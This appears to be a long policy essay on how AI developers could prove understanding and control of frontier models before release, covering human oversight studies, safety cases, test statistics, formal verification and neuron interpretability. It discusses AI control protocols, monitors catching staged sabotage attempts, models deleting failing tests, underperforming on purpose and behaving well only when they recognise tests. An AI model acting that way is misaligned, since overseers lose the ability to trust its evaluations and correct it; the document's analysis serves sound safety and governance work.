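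Engineers can control a machine by setting limits in advance or by having a person judge its actions as they happen. A car's fuel injector acts too fast for anyone to supervise, but advance limits work because engineers can specify the conditions it will meet. Nobody can specify everything a general-purpose model might be asked to do, so someone has to judge at least some of its actions as they happen and understand them quickly enough to intervene.

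### What a control requirement could demand

A rule could require a developer to have any or all of these powers:

- **Stopping:** halting every running copy of the model. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required this.
- **Correcting:** changing the model's behaviour after finding a fault, and confirming that the change worked.
- **Limiting:** restricting which accounts, networks, tools and money the model can reach.
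- **Withdrawing:** ending access for all users after release, including businesses that have built products on the model.
- **Assigning:** naming a person who has the authority and the means to do each of these in time.

People can control a harm only if they can stop it in time, which means noticing the problem, deciding what to do, and having the command take effect before the system does the harm. If a monitor takes 30 minutes to flag an agent's action, a manager takes 10 minutes to decide, and the shutdown is instant, the company has no control over any harm that takes less than 40 minutes.

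For each risk, Manheim and Homewood want companies to document the method of control or oversight, the human's role, the ways the method could fail, and the plan for reviewing it. They also adapted a Microsoft maturity model that an auditor could use to grade a company.

| Level | What the company does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Has no clear view of its risks or of how its controls address them, and publishes nothing about its process |
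| 2 | Publicises some safeguards, but these miss key risks |
| 3 | Maps risks and safeguards publicly and correctly, but does not monitor every important risk |
| 4 | Matches documented safeguards to risks, but only at some stages of the model's life or without continuous monitoring and planned reviews |
| 5 | Covers every appropriate risk it has found or that others have disclosed for similar systems, publishes its safeguards before even internal deployment, and watches for new risks |

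The scale grades a company's diligence and openness, so a company could score well while running a system that nobody can control. Manheim and Homewood accept that for some systems no existing method is enough. A release rule would need to allow for that conclusion, and a grade alone doesn't.

### Meaningful human control

The debate over autonomous weapons produced a more demanding idea of control. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the term "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. The word "meaningful" excludes cases such as an operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on. The term still has no agreed definition, and the US directive on autonomous weapons uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" instead.

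*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) takes its definition of control from the philosophy of free will. A person with a severe phobia of open spaces may see an excellent reason to go outside, such as a neighbour in danger, and still be unable to go. The person's own mind keeps them inside, but reasons can't change what they do. The paper concludes that causing an outcome is not enough to control it, and proposes two conditions for control, tracking and tracing.

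Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts, even when circumstances change. For example, an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies seemed to do it very well, but it did not track the difference between the animals. It relied on snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf.

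Tracing means that the system's actions lead back to at least one person who designs or uses it, and who understands what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose programmers know its limits but assume that the commanders will decide when to use it. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No single person has both the necessary knowledge and the sense of responsibility, so the weapon is outside meaningful human control.

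*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that engineers usually emphasise the causal link between a controller and a machine, while tracking concerns whether the machine's behaviour varies with people's reasons and goals. On this account, the controller doesn't have to be nearby or act at the last moment. A self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists could still be under meaningful human control if planners kept cyclists out of its lane.

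Meaningful human control is not enough to make a system safe to release, because the human may have bad aims. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a weapon can be under meaningful human control when a commander knowingly uses it for an unlawful attack. A model that faithfully helped a criminal could also meet their definition. Their account also leaves open whose reasons count. This question is harder for a public chatbot than for a weapon, because the chatbot's developer, its users and the people they affect may want different things. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, a review of the medical literature, found frequent mentions of tracing and tracking but no consistent view of which conditions are essential for such control.

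Tracing is nevertheless easier to write into a rule than tracking. A regulator could require a named person who knows the system's limits, accepts responsibility for it and has the authority to stop it. Tracking is much harder to verify because it depends on how the system would behave in situations testers may never have tried.

### How control and understanding come apart

In June 2026, Anthropic was able to switch off Claude Fable 5 for all customers even though nobody fully understood how the model worked internally. A developer could also understand a model completely and have no control over it, for instance after publishing the weights.

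Control is only partly separable from understanding. People can stop a system without knowing how it works, but they need to recognise a failure to know when to stop it. Manheim and Homewood point out that even in classical control theory, engineers can control a system only if they know how it behaves and get enough feedback from it. Correcting a system may require more knowledge than stopping it. An engineer who doesn't know why a coding model deletes failing tests can train it not to, but may be unable to tell whether the tendency has gone or now appears only in situations nobody tests. A rule that mentions only control would therefore still require some understanding.

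### Cases that strain the definition

A developer can't recall a model after publishing its weights, and so gives up most of the powers listed above. Manheim and Homewood write that a developer needs some other argument for releasing such a model. It could argue that people cannot misuse the model in certain ways, that misuse by others is not its responsibility, or that the foreseeable misuse is small compared with the benefits. They found it reasonable to release chatbots on such grounds in 2025, but added that this might soon change for frontier models. The argument about responsibility does not reduce the danger. Taken literally, a control requirement would forbid open weights for every model it covered, including harmless ones, so its drafters would have to decide whether evidence of harmlessness could replace control.

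Control also weakens when thousands of agents act at once. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the point at which agents produce more activity than people can review "oversight saturation". If 1,000 agents each make one important decision an hour and each decision takes two minutes to review, the company needs 34 reviewers working without breaks. Real agents can act far more often. A manager might still be able to stop them all, but nobody would be judging what each one did. Automated limits could do some of the judging, and the company's claim to control would then depend on those limits rather than on its reviewers. Saturation can go unnoticed for a long time because it begins well before any visible failure.

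A stop button that works perfectly does not keep harm under control if nobody knows when to press it. An agent that slowly introduces subtle errors into a company's accounts, for example, may never trigger an alarm. A rule could address this by requiring developers to say in advance which observations would oblige the named person to stop the system, but it would cover only the failures that somebody had thought of.

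The opposite problem arises when everyone can see that a system is failing but stopping it would do serious harm. If a failing model dispatches a region's ambulances and the human dispatchers left years ago, an official who refuses to switch it off may be acting reasonably. Control over such a system depends on having a fallback, such as a simpler program or staff who still practise the work. It also depends on the setting, which can change after release. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car that pulls over and waits for instructions if something goes wrong. This works only if somebody notices, so it fails if the operator starts using the car for deliveries with nobody inside. A developer can't know on release day how dependent its customers will become, so somebody would have to check the fallback again later.

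### Whether human overseers catch mistakes

Powers to control an AI system are of little use if the people who hold them don't notice errors. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policy documents on how public bodies should supervise algorithms. Some restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, others emphasized that officials could overrule it, and seven called for "meaningful" human input without defining the word precisely.

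Green found that most of the evidence was against the assumption behind these policies. London police officers who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges did overrule algorithms that estimated defendants' risk, but frequently to detain people the algorithms recommended releasing. Explanations sometimes made people trust wrong advice more. Green concluded that such policies give false reassurance and shift the blame for bad algorithms onto frontline staff.

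However, child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. Also, many of Green's examples concern predictions about people, which an official often can't check when making a decision, whereas a programmer reviewing code can at least run it.

Newer experiments measure automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, at 82% and 46%. The AI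 was simulated, though, and doctors might learn to distrust a real product that was wrong so often.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,784 online workers in the United States. Each worker checked ten figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required applying the definitions they had been given. Some workers had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one, and this extra effort made them reject fewer. They missed more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse, at 68% compared with 66% for the other workers.

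A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no clear difference. Workers who viewed AI favourably missed more errors than sceptical ones. It is less certain that their attitudes explain this, because Beck and colleagues could not assign attitudes at random and had measured them for fewer than half of the workers.

In the experiment closest to how AI agents are used today, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (*Looks Fine to Me*, 2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills each complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible check in two, and passed the check but contained a silent defect in two. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that passing the check did not guarantee correct code.

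The participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, and frequent use of AI agents made no difference. A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those two groups contained 12 and 6 people, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The finding about confidence is firmer, and it means that a reviewer's satisfaction is poor evidence of control.

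One hospital trial, however, found good evidence that doctors did not copy a chatbot's assessments wholesale. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This comparison did not measure how many of the chatbot's mistakes the doctors caught. Automation bias also appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The experiments therefore show that a developer can't assume human oversight works, especially against errors that look plausible, though they don't prove that it always fails.

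### The case for better-designed oversight

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) agree that current oversight works badly and argue that it gets worse with use. People who approve an agent's requests all day stop reading them, and people who no longer do the underlying work lose the skill to judge it. If developers then treat quick approvals as a sign of success and train on them, they may produce agents whose plans are easy to approve rather than good.

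Mitchell and colleagues nevertheless think that better design can make oversight work. They suggest that reviewers write down their own judgement before seeing the agent's, and that agents present related changes together instead of interrupting for each one. Employers should give reviewers breaks and regular practice without AI, and should not choose reviewers who benefit from an approval. Employers can also plant errors in an agent's output and rest or retrain a reviewer who misses them. Planted errors would be particularly useful under a release rule because a regulator could compare the share that reviewers catch with a required minimum.

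Some critics expect people to adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while a person using an agent is expected to authorise a series of actions as they happen. Others expect clearer explanations and better logs to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues think these are necessary but doubt that a tired reviewer will read them.

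The evidence for the remedies is weaker than the evidence for the problem. Mitchell and colleagues collected remedies from several fields, added some of their own and did not test them together. Early evidence suggests that users dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance, and recording how carefully employees review an agent's work is a form of surveillance. The best support for the remedies comes from Dissanayake and colleagues, whose participants readily identified faults when a failed check exposed them, so making more faults visible may help more than asking people to concentrate harder.

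Green would make public agencies prove that human oversight works before they use an algorithm. An agency would have to justify the algorithm's use in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight is effective, and could not use it until the public had reviewed and approved the justification. This is a kind of pre-release requirement, though it applies to the agency using the system, not the developer. It also avoids treating the mere presence of a human as a safeguard.

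### Looking for hazards in the whole organisation

An attentive reviewer can still fail if the alert arrives late or nobody has the authority to act on it. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used methods from safety engineering to look for such problems. They studied loss of control in internal deployment, which they define as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt changes made through AI in time to prevent serious harm. They used public documents to model a generic frontier AI company whose engineers use a coding agent, and assumed that the company already had monitoring, human code review and restrictions on what the agent could do.

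A review of companies' published safety frameworks treated them as plans and checked who was supposed to carry out each action. Four actions had no named person or team, including pausing or restricting a model. The frameworks gave someone the authority to expand a deployment but gave nobody the authority to shrink it. Companies may have assigned these jobs privately, but an outsider can't confirm it.

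They also examined how a correct command could still fail. In one scenario, the security team orders an agent to stop only after it has produced something harmful, because the approval procedure was slow or the warning was stuck in a queue. No component has broken, but the delay between the people and the agent creates a hazard that an evaluation of the model alone would miss.

Carlucci and colleagues used another method to study how safeguards that work well at first could weaken through ordinary use. Over several months, managers grant exceptions to access rules, engineers remove alarms that have never caught anything, and the same number of reviewers handle more and more code. Each decision may be sensible but still reduces the margin of safety. A new model can also arrive overnight while monitors are still calibrated for the old one. As agents write more of the company's tests and documentation,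 their mistakes can become part of the standard that reviewers use to judge later work.

Carlucci and colleagues identified these hazards as possible but did not confirm that any of them occurs at a real company. They relied on published descriptions instead of watching people work, and used language models to suggest some of the scenarios. Their analysis of gradual weakening also excludes deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards, including attempts by a model.

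The results of a check made only on release day may not hold later. A successful shutdown drill, for example, tests the staff, alarms and model in place at the time, all of which may be different six months later. Carlucci and colleagues propose that companies regularly report figures such as the time between an alert and an intervention, the amount of AI-written code per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions to access rules. Companies would publish summaries and give an auditor the full data in confidence, because the details could help an attacker.

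## How a developer could prove understanding and control

A pre-release requirement has to specify what happens when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a regulator and a developer disagree about whether a new model would help a novice make a biological weapon, and the test results fit both views. The developer can release the model if the regulator has to show that it is dangerous, but not if the developer has to show that it is safe.

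### The burden and the standard of proof

If developers must prove that their models are safe, they will have to hold back some harmless ones, and users will wait some months longer for a useful product. But if regulators must prove that a model is dangerous, they will let some dangerous models through, and nobody can reverse a mistaken release of open weights.

The burden of proof also affects how much evidence anyone collects. The developer has the model, the training records and the staff who know them best. It benefits from not looking for danger if the regulator must prove danger, whereas every gap in the evidence counts against the release if the developer must prove safety. Ryan Greenblatt's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, published by Redwood Research, describes a related political effect. The public could hear the same sparse evidence described as companies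 being unable to argue for safety, which sounds like a reason to pause, or as nobody having compelling evidence of risk, which sounds like a reason to go ahead.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) would put the burden of proof on developers only above some threshold of risk or capability. That seems right, because demanding proof for every weak model would be expensive and protect almost nobody.

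The standard of proof is separate from the burden of proof, because a developer who bears the burden can still meet it easily if the standard is low. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives a 0.1% chance of catastrophe during deployment as an example of a limit, and calls for lower limits for worse outcomes, as in aviation. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that the evidence required should also depend on whether people can reverse an error and what alternatives they have. It accepts that people can sometimes be justified in acting without establishing a single explanation. On that view, a developer might not need a full account of a model's internals for a use where mistakes are easy to undo.

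### Safety cases

Clymer and colleagues worked out in detail how an AI developer could present such proof as a safety case. Theirs was among the first work to apply the method to frontier models, and the UK's AI Security Institute has since built templates on it. They propose six steps:

1. Define the whole system, including the models, other software and staff, and say where the developer wants to deploy it.
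2. Turn "no catastrophe" into specific outcomes that must not happen, such as the model's weights leaving the company's servers.
3. Justify assumptions about the setting, for example that outsiders can't steal the weights.
4. Divide the system into small groups of components, such as one AI agent and the monitor that checks it.
5. Show that each group is unlikely to cause an unacceptable outcome alone.
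6. Show that the groups are unlikely to cause one together.

For the last two steps, a developer can use four kinds of argument. Clymer and colleagues explain them by asking why a robber won't steal a diamond.

| Argument | Why the diamond is safe | What the developer claims | How the claim can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The robber is an infant | The system couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | The system gains the ability, or testers overlook it |
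| Control | The robber is in jail | Restrictions would stop the system even if it tried its best to cause one | It finds a way out that nobody tested |
| Trustworthiness | The robber doesn't steal | The system could cause one but reliably behaves as intended | It misbehaves on rare inputs or in unfamiliar conditions |
| Deference | The head of the security company vouches for it | A credible AI adviser judges the system safe | The adviser is wrong or dishonest |

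They expected developers to move down this table as models improved, and companies have already begun to rely on safeguards instead of inability. None of the arguments alone shows that humans both understand and control the system.

### A case for a coding assistant

Imagine a company that wants to offer a coding assistant to 500 businesses for six months. The assistant edits a customer's code and tests it in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. One unacceptable outcome is that it plants a hidden flaw in software that hospitals or power grids depend on. The part of the safety case about that outcome might look like this, with invented numbers:

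| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Over six months, the chance of a catastrophe from a planted flaw is below 0.1% | The four claims below |
| Every change passes through the company's monitor | Software that blocks unmonitored changes, and an audit of a pilot |
| The chance that the assistant makes a competent attempt is at most 5% | Simulated use, training records and research on its internals |
| If it does, the chance that an attempt succeeds before the company catches one is about 1% | 1,000 staged attacks |
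| Copies of the assistant can't overwhelm the monitor by acting together | Limits on communication between copies, and tests under heavy load |

In the staged attacks, the company has a version of the assistant try its best to plant a flaw. Of 1,000 attempts, the monitor catches 900, 10 succeed, and 90 fail unnoticed. *Safety Cases* gives a formula for a company that withdraws all its systems as soon as it catches a clear attempt. If attempts are independent, the chance that one succeeds before one is caught is the success rate divided by the sum of the success and catch rates, here 10/910, or 1.1%. Multiplying this by the 5% chance that the assistant makes any attempt gives 0.055%, which is under the limit.

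The result is fragile. An assistant that fails without being noticed may learn from the failure, so Clymer and colleagues suggest letting the attacker practise first. If practice raises the successes to 30 and lowers the catches to 870, the estimated risk rises to 0.17%, above the 0.1% limit, and the case fails. The assumed 5% chance of an attempt matters even more and has the weakest support. If an attempt were certain, the risk would be 1.1% even without practice, eleven times the limit. The company is therefore relying on a claim about what the model tends to do when it has a real opportunity, a kind of claim Hubinger thought behavioural tests could not establish.

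Small doubts also add up in a long argument. If a case needs ten independent claims and each is 99% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 90%. If any of them is false, the case no longer rules out a catastrophe, although one may not follow.

To meet a requirement for understanding and control, the company would have to add claims about both. Its engineers might explain why the assistant sometimes deletes failing tests, predict how a change in training would affect this behavior, and then make the change to check their prediction. The person approving the release could supply a Personal Understanding Statement. To demonstrate control, the company could run unannounced drills to show that a named manager can stop every copy of the assistant within ten minutes.

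### What safety engineers find missing

The imagined company starts its safety case after the model is finished. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, consider this late start the main fault of AI safety cases. In established practice, engineers begin the case when they begin designing the system and maintain it until they retire the system. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout its development, and a bird-strike test is only one part of the argument for its safety. AI developers mostly argue that they tested a finished model and found nothing bad enough to stop its release.

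Feakins and colleagues propose that developers identify hazards early, remove those they can, make the rest less likely or less severe, and have a named person accept the remaining risk. Their example is a model's knowledge of chemical and biological weapons. A developer can't remove all of this knowledge from an enormous set of training data, so it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, adds other safeguards and records the remaining risk. For the coding assistant, the developer would have to explain in its case why it rewarded the model for passing tests and what it did to discourage cheating. This would bring the case closer to meeting Hubinger's demand that developers know why training produced the model they got.

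They also found gaps in the arguments themselves. One published template offers evidence but no argument for its claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. Test results don't support a claim until someone explains why they bear on it. For example, if 10,000 attempts to reach the internet from a sandbox all fail, the failures are good evidence of isolation only if the attempts covered every possible route.

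The criticism is sound, but the remedy may be harder to apply to AI than to engines, because AI developers often can't predict what a design change will do. Feakins and colleagues offer an example case that covers two hazards and takes its evidence from published research, so it shows how to lay out an argument but not whether any real model could pass. They also recommend the British principle of reducing risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. People who disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction will also disagree about when that point has come.

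### Stating the assumptions behind the tests

Safety cases for AI depend heavily on evaluations, and Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, would make developers publish and defend the assumptions behind them. For an existing model, they identify three:

- The testers have considered every route to serious harm.
- A model that fails a proxy task, a safe stand-in for a dangerous one, can't do the dangerous task either.
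- The testers have brought out the model's full abilities.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people. Testers can study what attackers know and give themselves advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to justify the assumptions for a model that acts on its own, because it might find a route no human has thought of or underperform on purpose.

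Forecasts about future models need more assumptions, including that warning signs will appear long enough before a dangerous ability for testers to catch them. Nobody can currently predict how long that gap will be, or even show that there will be one.

They propose that regulators halt development, not just release, if a developer can't justify its assumptions. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold "with very high probability". Taken literally, this would stop much of today's frontier development, an outcome that some supporters would welcome but most companies wouldn't. It is hard to dispute the proposal's more modest point that if a developer can't justify the assumptions, its results support conclusions only about the specific tests it ran.

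### How many clean tests are enough

Even when the assumptions hold, showing that failures are very rare takes very many tests. If a model fails at rate p, the chance that it passes all of n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, which is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n tests without a failure. Drug-safety specialists use the same formula for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

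To show a failure rate below one in a million, a developer needs about three million clean tests. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million. Checking three million results at one minute each would take a person 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. Automated graders are much faster, but they miss some failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. If a grader misses half of all failures, the developer needs six million clean results.

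A failure rate of one in a million may also be too high. A service that handles 100 million tasks a day would have 100 failures daily. This might be acceptable if each failure were a broken spreadsheet, but not if each were a successful attack on a hospital. To expect no more than one failure a day, the developer would need to show a rate of one in 100 million, which takes about 300 million tests without a failure.

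Developers can reduce the number of tests they need by adding independent safeguards. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 tasks and a monitor misses one in 1,000 of those cases, harmful actions get through about once in a million tasks. Testing the model and the monitor separately takes thousands of trials instead of millions. But multiplying the two rates is valid only if the failures are independent. A model that misbehaves mainly when it predicts the monitor will miss it would break this assumption.

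The 3/n formula also requires test tasks to be a fair sample of real ones. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that completes a million miles safely, after which other drivers become used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. The old record no longer describes the new conditions. (They say the car's failure rate is then probably below one per million miles, which is generous, since a car with exactly that rate would have a 37% chance of completing the test without a failure.)

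The formula fails more completely if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose the model always behaves well in tests it recognises, and recognises 99% of them. Of three million clean tests, only 30,000 are evidence of how it behaves in real use, so the upper limit is one failure in 10,000 tasks, or 10,000 failures a day for the same service. If the model recognises every test, the results give no upper limit at all. Developers usually don't know what share the model recognises, so they can't correct for the problem by running more tests of the same kind.

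### What a formal proof would cover

A mathematical proof could avoid this problem because it can cover every possible input, including those no tester would try. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Russell, call their programme guaranteed safe AI. It has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
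- a verifier, which produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, that others can check

Engineers might try to prove that no program the coding assistant writes can open a network connection from inside the sandbox. The proof would hold even if the assistant were trying to escape and knew when it was being tested. It wouldn't require anyone to understand the assistant's internals, so it would be evidence of control but not of understanding.

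The proof would not cover a faulty chip if the world model assumed working hardware. It also would not cover an engineer who copies harmful code out of the sandbox by hand, or show whether code that never touches the network is safe for a hospital to use. Engineers could write a broader specification, but they would need a mathematical definition of harm and a model of hospitals.

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers verified that the code was free of certain internal faults, but they didn't prove that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributed only about a fifth of the risk to software. According to the article, proofs of real-world safety are especially doubtful in biology. In 2022, researchers simulated a very simple cell for 20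 minutes of its life, which is far from predicting what a new virus would do to a human body.

One commenter replied that this criticism applies to a more ambitious proposal than the one being made. Advocates have also suggested narrower guarantees, such as a proof that a DNA-printing machine can't make certain pathogens. This is much more feasible because engineers can check against a list of forbidden sequences without simulating a body, but the guarantee wouldn't cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

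Dalrymple and colleagues further reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The model can also include its own uncertainty. If it has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong at each step, a proof covering 1,000 steps holds in reality with a probability of at least 99.9%, but over a million steps that minimum falls to 37%. They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, it must be possible to model the world accurately enough to prove safety. This is less convincing, because an AI might predict the world well using knowledge that no human can inspect or turn into equations.

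A less ambitious approach is to have an AI write ordinary software and verify the software instead of the AI. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares this to a physicist who could write down a method for steering a rocket but not the method their brain uses to recognise their mother. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports this approach but doesn't think it can replace work on the safety of general AI, partly because companies that sold only such software would struggle to compete.

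### The danger of paper safety

A developer can produce a long safety case without making anything safer. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, which Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the inquiry, calls "paper safety" in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. He writes that the defence ministry paid the manufacturers several hundred thousand pounds to write it, but few of the people who flew and maintained the aircraft knew it existed. Officials approved it during a PowerPoint session, although 40% of the risks in it, including the fatal one, still lacked a proper solution.

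The safety case's writers had set out to show that the aircraft was safe, which made it easy to overlook reasons why it wasn't. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write. Length makes the problem worse. Hazards Forum's *Risk, Regulation and Innovation* puts offshore safety cases at 400 to 800 pages, which very few of the workers they are meant to protect will read.

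Greenblatt expects AI companies to repeat these mistakes. He thinks a researcher who has to argue that a model is safe will start to think like an advocate, and he doubts that a company would stop if the argument failed. He prefers a risk report, in which the company presents the evidence for and against danger and independent experts comment on it. One reader doubted that a new name would make companies more candid. Anthropic's first risk report was 104 pages long, and *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on it, noted that some risks were missing and asked for a section explaining why.

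Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly, and he did not want to abolish them. He recommended short "risk cases" that the people who operate the equipment help to write. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) builds criticism into the method. After each level of the argument, the people writing the case look for evidence that a claim is false, or that it doesn't follow from its support, before they continue. Independent reviewers then examine the whole case. Clymer and colleagues propose that outside experts write a rival case arguing that the system is dangerous, so that a regulator hears both sides. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's defence ministry considered risk cases and rejected them, and that their inventor meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. Neither objection shows that a rival case would work badly for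 AI.

There is little evidence that any of this prevents accidents. Hawkins illustrates the method with an imagined insulin pump and doesn't compare accident rates. In an earlier paper, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins treated the risk of confirmation bias as a credible objection, but added that people could ask of any safety activity whether it works and is worth its cost. The Nimrod inquiry shows that a bad safety case can give false confidence, but it can't establish that the aircraft would have been safer without one.

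Greenblatt's objection is strongest when safety cases are voluntary, because a company that can't write a convincing one may release its model anyway. He agrees that the burden of proof should fall on developers, and thinks they could include a safety case in a risk report for others to criticise. If the law required a convincing safety case, a weak one could stop a release, provided that the regulator was willing to reject it. The company would also have a stronger motive to make a weak case look convincing, so the regulator would need to test the claims.

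## How well today's models are understood and controlled

No developer could meet a strict pre-release requirement today. The developer would have to explain why its model behaves well, predict what the model will do in dangerous situations that nobody can stage, and stop or correct it before it does serious harm. Developers can do parts of this, and more than they could a year ago, but their evidence is much stronger for ordinary behaviour than for the rare failures that would worry a regulator most.

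AI companies admit that they don't fully understand their models. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that outsiders are right to be alarmed when they learn that developers don't know how their own models work. He called this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Researchers had spent years trying to build the equivalent of a highly accurate MRI scanner for AI models, and he thought they might now succeed before models become overwhelmingly powerful.

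### Reading single neurons

One way to study a network is to look at its neurons, the small units that each produce one number, called an activation, for every token. Researchers collect the text or images that activate a neuron strongly and look for what they have in common. This worked poorly at first because some neurons responded to unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts. That would mean neurons can't be interpreted directly, so researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, which are separate models designed to separate the first model's activations into parts that are easier to interpret.

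Ambitious reverse-engineering disappointed some of the people who knew it best. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from this approach. It now picks specific safety problems and checks whether its methods help solve them.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that interpretability researchers had misread their evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks a neuron that seemed to respond to both cats and cars was responding to a V shape that both have. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes retraining InceptionV1 with the same size and data but later improvements to its design. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer made sense, but in the retrained version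 99 to 100% were easy to interpret.

Results for language models were similar. In the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units. Roughly 90% of these halves had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% still made no sense. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure. Many neurons that seemed to mix unrelated things had developed in steps. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

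Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the 90% a rough pointer, because the figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. The general finding also has earlier support from Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026). Their January paper, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, showed that researchers need no more neurons than autoencoder features to describe what a model computes, which removes one reason for training an autoencoder as a second model.

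Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* describes a neuron in an open Llama model that activates on text about password cracking and on text about the Gospels. In both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John", for the tool John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, which explains the seemingly arbitrary mixture. An automated description of what activates the neuron had missed this connection. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

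The most detailed measurements come from Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026). They tested another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each time it ran, they zeroed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the parts they studied. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. Its predictions evidently depend mostly on a small number of strong activations, which leaves much less to explain.

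They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons and tested whether the descriptions were useful. A model that saw only a description could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted the values its description implied. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that any substitute could have repaired. These tests fit Sharkey and colleagues' demand that an explanation should let people predict or control something. But random text is an easy comparison, and a 2.9% rise in average loss could hide a large change in something the model does once in a million conversations.

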